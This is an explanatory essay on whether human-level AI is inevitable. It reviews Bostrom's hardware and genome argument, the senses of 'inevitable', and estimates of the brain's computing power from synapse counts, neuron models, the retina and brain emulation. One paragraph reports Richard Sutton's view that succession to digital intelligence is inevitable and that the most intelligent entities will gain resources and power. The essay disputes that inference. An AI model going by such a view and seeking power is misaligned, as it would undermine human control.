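# Whether AGI can be avoided: brain-scale computing power, the genetic basis of intelligence and the case for inevitability

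## The argument that human-level AI is inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers argue that it is inevitable, and one version of the argument starts from the human brain, a physical object that already does everything AGI would have to do. On this view, computers will eventually match the brain's computing power, leaving only the right design to be found. The inherited part of the brain's design is small enough to fit in the DNA of a single fertilised cell. These writers conclude that somebody will sooner or later find the right design and build it.

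Predictions of this kind are older than the present AI industry. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, asserted in 1983 that a technological transformation of humanity was inevitable, and thought the outcome more certain than the technical route to it, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. The argument from the brain tries to supply the route. It has five premises:

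1. The brain is a physical system, and a computer could match its abilities.
2. The brain's computing capacity is finite, and people can estimate it.
3. Computer hardware is reaching that capacity or has already passed it.
4. What remains missing is a design of limited size. The genome contains it, and researchers can discover it.
5. Somebody will build it.

Premises 2 and 3 together form the hardware argument, the claim that human-level AI will follow once available computing power nears the brain's capacity. Premise 4 is the genetic argument. Neither argument is enough alone, because human-level AI requires both a program and a computer powerful enough to run it.

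### Neurons, genomes and computing power

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Branches called dendrites pick up signals from other cells. If these signals push the voltage across the neuron's membrane past a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down a long fibre called the axon. The ends of the axon almost touch other neurons, at junctions called synapses. The spike can release chemicals there that cross the gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and neuroscientists often summarise this strength as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of how brains learn.

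The genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence made from four kinds of chemical unit, with a copy in nearly every cell. Some stretches, called genes, specify proteins, and others affect when and where cells make them. These instructions influence how cells divide, migrate and connect to form a brain, and experience then alters its synapses for decades. So the "design" in premise 4 is something like a recipe for growing a brain that can learn, and it does not include what an adult knows.

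The usual unit of computer work is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by its own weight and add up the results, which takes about 2,000 FLOP.

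In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, given the right software. This comparison does not assume that brains do floating point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to bridge a river with bricks and has only a steel bridge to study. The builder can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the job of the steel, but this does not reveal the smallest number that would do, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Likewise, the brain's "capacity" in premise 2 is best taken as an amount of computing that would be enough. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections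 for moving data.

Producing an AI system and running it require very different amounts of computing. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate the system. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of a network over many examples. Training involves running the system many times, so the total becomes large. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at full speed, the classification would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training about 28 hours. The amount of computing used to run a system is also partly a matter of choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes large gains on mathematics and programming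 tasks from "inference-time scaling", in which a trained model uses more computing for intermediate steps before it answers.

Premise 3 is therefore ambiguous. Hardware that matches the brain's running compute could operate a human-level system if one existed, but producing that system might take vastly more compute. However, Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Plentiful hardware can therefore substitute for some of the discovery that premise 4 requires.

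### Bostrom's version of 1998

The clearest early statement of the full argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which outlined the case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He treated human-level AI as the stage before it, and most of the paper is about how to reach that stage.

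Bostrom dealt with premise 1 briefly. He assumed that quantum effects play no functional part in high-level models of the brain, and thought the contrary view implausible. For premise 2 he estimated the brain's capacity in two ways, by counting synapses and the signals that cross them, and by scaling up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already partly reproduce. The two estimates were far apart, and he used them as upper and lower bounds. For premise 3 he extrapolated Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. He thought the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, after which a forecaster would have to look directly at what physics allows.

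He proposed solving the software problem by copying the brain's basic principles. He thought a machine that learns as a child does would need fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich supply of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could provide the input, and there were probably few learning rules, perhaps two or three. The architecture worried him more, because the approach would become unexpectedly hard if each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. He argued from the flexibility of the cortex that little such hardwiring exists. This argument is close to premise 4 but does not rest on the size of the genome. The amount of information in the genome separately limits how much could be inborn, whatever experiments on the cortex show.

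Bostrom argued that AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s because the machines of the time were far too weak for any program to have succeeded. He took the failures as evidence that the task was harder than the pioneers had thought, but not that it was impossible. He based premise 5 on commercial and military demand.

These steps were not equally well supported. The hardware step rested on decades of measurements and a chip industry that planned around the trend. The date for the software step rested on the assumption that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, which Bostrom himself called "a wild guess". A reader could therefore accept the whole hardware calculation and still have no firm idea when AGI would come.

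In a postscript of 12 March 2008, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he gave less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. He had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. He could doubt the date without withdrawing any step of the argument. If, for illustration, each of five steps had an 80% chance of happening on schedule, given the ones before it, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Without a deadline the chance would be higher, because a step that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt.

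### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People use "inevitable" for at least four claims about AGI, and the five premises support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it needs from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | People could, in principle, build a machine that matches the brain's abilities | Premise 1, and from premise 2 only that the brain's capacity is finite |
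| Likely eventually | Somebody will probably build one, with no deadline | The above, plus sufficient hardware at some time, a design within researchers' reach, and continued effort |
| Likely by a given date | Somebody will probably build one before a stated year | All five premises, with numbers and rates attached |
| Cannot be prevented | No decision by governments, companies or anyone else would stop it | A stronger premise 5: somebody will build it whatever others do |

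Chalmers (2010), a philosopher of mind, argues in *The Singularity* that human-level AI is possible, and his argument does not depend on the genome. He holds that the brain is a machine, made of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. People will have the capacity to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be human-level AI. Someone who copied a finished brain would not have to know how a genome produces one, so AGI would still be possible if the genetic argument failed. To deny that possibility, a critic has to attack premise 1, as the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose did in different ways.

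Human-level AI is likely eventually, and not just possible, only if somebody is likely to find a workable design, and even a small design can be very hard to find. A number 100 binary digits long fits on one line of paper, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such numbers, and a person guessing blindly would have almost no chance of finding the right one. A design's limited size limits how much there is to discover. Whether researchers discover it depends on clues, and above all on whether designs that are partly right work partly well, so that each success points towards the next. Premise 4 therefore makes two claims, that the design is limited in size and that researchers will find it, and evidence about the size of the genome bears directly only on the first.

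A more general reason to expect human-level AI is that possible technologies tend to be developed eventually. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. A neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and knowledge improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some technology is consistent with physics but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or if people never develop some possible technology even though they continue to develop others. He adds that people might obtain a capability without using it.

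These arguments don't show that human-level AI will arrive in the coming decades, although the word "inevitable" makes that easy to forget. In *On Inevitability*, an essay against the belief that superintelligence must come, Borretti (2026) objects that the word "quantifies over the entire future of humanity", a span in which almost anything will happen. People then move from what machines may be a million years from now to the conclusion that companies might as well build them today, an inference Borretti parodies as "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" Borretti proposes writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years, which at least forces the speaker to name a period.

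In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than one-half. His main argument required only that it come "before long", which he defined as within centuries. He distrusted dates based on hardware trends because he thought the history of AI showed that the main bottleneck was software.

Chalmers attached one more condition, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He did not think that considerations internal to AI could rule these out. This seems right, and it means that premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if people can prevent AGI. Those premises do affect how hard prevention would be. A ban would have to reach a great many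 people if a brain's worth of computing is cheap and the design is simple, but only a few if training takes enormous data centres. How long a ban must last also matters. A thirty-year ban would defeat a forecast that AGI will arrive within twenty years, but not the claim that AGI is likely eventually.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward), has made an argument that relies on premise 5 but not on any estimate of the brain's computing power. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain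 resources and power over time. The lack of a single authority makes prevention harder, but Sutton's conclusion also requires that separate authorities could never agree on prevention, which does not follow.

Politicians have used the same idea as a reason to leave AI development alone. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal treated attempts to pause or curb AI as unfeasible, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Fisher and Severini argue that governments and companies that expect AGI to come regardless have a strong incentive to build it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

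## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

The most common way to put a number on the brain's capacity is to count its parts and how often they signal. The calculation multiplies four factors:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of synapses in the brain, and multiplying that by the third gives the number of spikes that arrive each second across all synapses. The fourth is the amount of arithmetic a computer would do to reproduce the effect of one arrival. Anatomists and physiologists can in principle measure the first three, but the fourth depends on how much detail a computer model of the brain has to include.

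Bostrom's 1998 estimate used 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second (100 hertz, or Hz) and 5 bits per signal:

- 10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses = 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses
- 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 signals per second = 5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second
- 5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷, and thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

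The last step treats each bit as one operation, which is questionable because a bit is a unit of information. Five bits can distinguish 32 signal strengths. Carlsmith cites a measurement of at least 4.7 bits per synapse, close to Bostrom's figure, but uses it to decide how precise the numbers in a model should be. On that reading, a single addition of two 8-bit numbers could handle the whole signal.

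### Replacing the old figures

In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, a figure Carlsmith relies on. The number of synapses is less certain, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Most estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

Bostrom's 100 Hz is much too high for an average firing rate. Some neurons can fire faster than that in bursts, but recordings from living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Even these may be too high, since recording methods tend to pick up active cells and miss silent ones. The brain's energy use provides a separate check, because every spike uses energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire at about 0.16 Hz on average, and that an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally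 uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz.

| Factor | Bostrom's value | Carlsmith's value | Effect on Bostrom's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ (rounded to 10¹¹) | 14% lower |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | From 5 times lower to 2 times higher |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 1,000 times lower |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 to 100 | From 5 times lower to 20 times higher |

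With 86 billion neurons, a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz and Bostrom's other two figures, the total is between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nearly all of the drop from Bostrom's estimate comes from the lower firing rate. The revised neuron count is the most reliable of the new measurements, but it barely changes the total. After the firing rate correction, the widest remaining range is in the number of operations per signal, which microscopy cannot narrow.

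### Carlsmith's three allowances

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. They were not a representative sample, and Carlsmith thought the selection probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. The resulting estimate allows separately for signals crossing synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, and for learning.

The first allowance starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per arrival, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, their channels open and close over many milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOP for this alone. Carlsmith uses an upper figure of 100 FLOP per arrival, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

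Firing decisions might look like a minor cost, since the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. But a model can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, once a second or less, while it may have to check a thousand times a second whether the neuron itself should fire. The frequent checks roughly make up for the smaller number of cells. Carlsmith compares three models, each scaled to 10¹¹ neurons:

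- A rectified linear unit, common in artificial networks, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain needs 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- Izhikevich's model uses two short equations to imitate many firing patterns seen in real neurons. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, calculates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total.

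Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require, and uses it as the high end.

The allowance for learning is the least certain, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Many biological changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or vanish in two weeks, so even a large calculation for each change would add little computation per second. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, which again gives a maximum of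 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The three high figures add up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith considers such precision misleading and gives the range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The top of this range matches Bostrom's rounded figure largely by coincidence. Bostrom combined a firing rate at least 100 times too high with a few operations per signal, while Carlsmith combined a realistic rate with up to 100 operations per signal. Other authors have published totals between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, but these add little support. Most of these authors multiplied the same factors, so an error in the method would affect most of the estimates.

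### How much a single neuron computes

The most serious case for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching tree along which a neuron's inputs arrive. Inputs can affect each other there before they reach the cell body, whereas the simplest models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. One cause is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage nearby is already raised. Several neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

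In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) describes how he, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. A good match required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA effect, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network in an early version of the work uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

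That figure now looks too high as a measure of what the neuron requires. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with far smaller networks. Their design uses one hidden layer to update a set of slowly fading memory values. It needed 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first sums neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

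The number of parameters can be roughly converted into operations per second. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, 8,000 parameters imply 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. This is less than a thousandth of the earlier total but still above Carlsmith's range. It is probably too high for a whole brain, because about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses. It could also be too low, because the networks imitate a simulation, and nobody knows how completely the simulation captures a living cell.

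The smaller networks still needed interactions between inputs. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the predictions became much worse. So dendrites seem to matter, and the dispute is about how much computing they add.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of the dendritic tree limits how much computation it can add. Suppose a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies one nonlinear function, meaning one whose output is not proportional to its input, at 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, the total could grow at most about elevenfold. But this limit assumes that the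 point model uses one FLOP for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's synapse allowance counts only the inputs that receive a spike. Compared with that smaller allowance, a hundred or a thousand branch calculations every millisecond could raise the total by a factor of 100 or more.

Recordings from groups of neurons support simpler models. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) tested how well a simple artificial neuron could predict a real neuron's activity from the activity of others. The model converts the weighted sum of its inputs into a probability of firing, with no interactions between inputs. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, the model used 214 inputs for a typical neuron and removed over 90% of the uncertainty about when that neuron was active. The figure was 91% in the mouse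 visual cortex and 62% in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, objects that a simple model can fit coarse recordings even if the cell's own computation is complicated. In one example, an imaginary neuron has two branches with three inputs on each. It fires with a probability of 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are active. When an observer can see every input, a model that adds their separate effects captures 55% of the available information about firing. When the observer sees only one combined signal at the cell body, the same kind of model captures 98.9% of the information that remains. The neuron still follows the same rule, but the combined signal hides the interactions between inputs.

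The objection is only partly right about Lynn's study. Lynn's 90% is a share of all the uncertainty about the neuron's activity, not just of the information left in the recordings, so the mouse recordings cannot have lost most of the relevant information. Dehghani is right, however, that the result does not reveal the mechanism. It is also not enough for a working simulation, which has to calculate each neuron's next state from earlier ones. Lynn's model predicts a neuron's activity from what others are doing in the same short window of time, about 30 milliseconds in the hippocampus, and two neurons may be active together because both respond to a third. The study makes the lower estimates more believable, but it does not show that a brain built from such simple units would work.

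Dendrites may also matter for learning. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments of a neuron let its synapses calculate error signals locally. Networks of such neurons could carry out a form of gradient descent. If brains work this way, some of the dendrites' complexity should be counted in the allowance for learning, where gradient descent increases the computing needed by only about a factor of two. But the review describes learning in real time, and a synapse that continuously updates its error signal would need computing even when no spike arrives.

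### Glia, timing, redundancy and noise

Some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, process signals as well as supporting neurons. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing, then trigger a change in behaviour. Including glia would probably not change the estimate much. The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as people used to believe, so assigning each as much computation as a neuron would at most double the total. Each also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Astrocytes might add more than this, because one human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses.

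Fine timing could raise the estimate further. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, then 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one FLOP per update require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, before any allowance for complications. Some neurons are even more precise, such as cells in the owl's auditory system that respond to differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. Bostrom thought such precision was limited to a few special functions and that one-millisecond steps would be enough for the rest. He calculated that these steps would raise his estimate tenfold, but he did not change it because his other figures already seemed too high.

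Redundancy in the brain, however, could make these estimates too high. Single neurons are unreliable, so large groups often have to fire together for a message to stand out from the noise. At some synapses, an arriving spike triggers the release of a chemical signal less than 10% of the time. A digital computer could represent the same message with one reliable number. Carlsmith cites a finding that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that the possible savings in computation are large.

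It is less clear whether anyone could make these savings in time to build the first human-level AI. Bostrom expected programmers to eventually replace modules of 1,000 neurons with something that needs much less computing power than 1,000 simulated neurons. But he noted that if they had to build a whole working brain first to learn how, the savings would come only after human-level AI existed.

Whole regions might even be unnecessary for some purposes. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet some of the very few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairment. Carlsmith does not cut the estimate by 80%, because the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and probably has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. Some tasks, such as surgery or calligraphy, may also depend on it.

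### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a more demanding goal than matching the brain's performance. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation, in their terms, only has to produce the same outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory or report that there was none.

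The cost depends on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked through the possibilities in a 2008 study, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, lists their figures for the three levels that participants at an expert workshop found most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
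| Spiking neural network | Neurons, synapses and individual spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |

The lowest figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, and the highest is a hundred million times it. These figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that applying the method from the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's table to a spiking network would mean multiplying 10¹⁵ components by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps per second, which gives 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸.

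Emulating a brain takes more computing power than reproducing its abilities because the modeller has less freedom to simplify. Someone who only wants the abilities can replace a thousand noisy neurons with one number, or a whole circuit with a better algorithm. Someone emulating a particular brain has to keep every component at the chosen level of detail and calculate its state at each small time step. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which details matter, and their candidates include glia, hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Until this is known, it is safer to include more detail.

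Their assessment of the hardware is more optimistic than one might expect from the largest of these numbers. Researchers can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system on a single graphics processor. Simulations on large clusters of these processors have approached the scale of the human brain, though with much simplified neurons. Memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains at this level of detail more than raw processing power does. These results apply to roughly the spiking-network level and do not show that anyone could run simulations at the two more detailed levels.

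Limited knowledge of nervous systems is a larger obstacle than computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every cell, simulating their firing would take only about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one modern graphics processor provides. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on the worm's wiring reproduced specific behaviours by 2025. A wiring map does not give the strength of each connection or the properties of each cell, and no recording method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

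### Sufficient and necessary computing power

A figure from counting is at best an amount of computing power that would be enough, not the minimum, like the number of bricks in Carlsmith's bridge comparison. Carlsmith shows how large the difference can be by applying the counting method to the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The investigator would have counted the transistors correctly, but transistors are the wrong level for estimating the chip's FLOP/s, and nobody knows whether synapses are the right level for the brain.

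The same reasoning applies to the deep network that imitates a single neuron. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but this does not mean that a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can. Predicting a neuron may likewise take more computation than the neuron usefully performs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are as powerful as the high estimates imply.

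The counting method can also give a figure that is too low. If the brain's abilities depend on something the model leaves out, a computer with the calculated FLOP/s could run the model but would not reproduce those abilities. Carlsmith's figures of 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s are the computing power needed to run models that seem detailed enough to Carlsmith and to some of the neuroscientists consulted, so 10¹³ is not a minimum and 10¹⁷ is not a guaranteed maximum.

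Premise 2 requires only an amount of computing power that is sufficient for human-level AI. A slower machine might also be enough, so human-level AI could arrive before hardware reaches that amount. Higher estimates have the same limitation. Even if emulating a brain takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a well-designed program might match the brain's abilities with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

To set a true minimum, someone would have to show that no program could do the same tasks with less computing. This is much harder than counting neurons and synapses. Even a task with small inputs and outputs can take a lot of computing. Factoring one 795-bit number into its two primes took about 900 years of processor time, although the question and answer fit in a few lines. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that occupy most of its resources.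 If so, the brain's own computing would be near the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

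## Estimates from comparable machines and from physical limits

Even with perfect counts of neurons and synapses, researchers would have to guess how much arithmetic each signal is equivalent to. Another approach avoids that guess by starting with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Researchers work out how much computing the job takes, then multiply by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. Other estimates start from the brain's energy use or the speed at which it moves information.

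### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It carries out the first stage of visual processing and sends the results onwards through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supposed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

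- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the size of the brain relative to the retina) = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

If one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, Moravec's estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Bostrom used as his lower bound. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

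The factor of 100,000 is uncertain. Moravec put the weight of the retina at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith cites another estimate of 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy. Size may also be the wrong basis for comparison. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which ratio is used, scaling up Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain.

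The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used neurons to scale from the retina to the whole brain. In *Brain limits* (1989), he estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second and noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate. But Merkle multiplied by only 100 to 10,000, so his totals imply that the retina performs 10¹⁰ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure. The two estimates agree partly because Merkle's higher figure for the retina offset his smaller multiplier.

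Moravec's calculation also leaves out much of what the retina does. The retina can anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapt to different light levels and suppress vision while the eyes jump. More recent work has tried to capture all of this by training neural networks to predict the firing of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Carlsmith scaled up two of these networks to a million cells. One, trained on recordings from primates, uses about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁴ in total. The other, trained on salamander cells, uses about 10⁷ per cell, or 10¹³ in total. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each cell. Scaled up to the whole brain, the networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

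These networks probably do more computing than the retina's job requires. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s whether it predicts one cell or 2,500, because its predictions for different cells share most of the computation. Carlsmith divided this figure by 2,500 to get an estimate per cell. A typical experiment involves only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by ten instead would make the estimate for the same retina about 200 times higher. The network also takes in only a black-and-white picture of 50 × 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier takes in a colour picture with 60 times as many values and names the object in it, yet at ten pictures a second it needs half as much computing.

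### The chess and memory checks

Moravec used chess to test his estimate that the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue's special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess, so he took the close match as support for his estimate.

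Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which would be an efficiency of less than one part in 10¹⁴. If efficiency varies that much between tasks, it could easily have been 1 in 3,000 for chess, and the same match would then have supported an estimate of about 10¹⁶ instructions per second. The estimate also depends on how good Deep Blue's program was. A better program could have played equally well with less computing, which would have lowered the estimate for the same human brain.

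Moravec also checked his estimate using memory capacity. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so this again gives 100 million MIPS. However, Moravec attributed that ratio to what customers want from a machine that works at human speed, and it has not held for the chips used in AI. The V100 graphics processor performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory, which is more than 3,000 operations per second for every byte.

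### Hearing, language and the visual cortex

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from software by Lloyd Watts that could locate sounds with about 10¹¹ calculations per second. He assigned 0.1% of the brain to this task, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. His best-known figure, in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is a hundred times higher, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second to simulate the function of every brain region.

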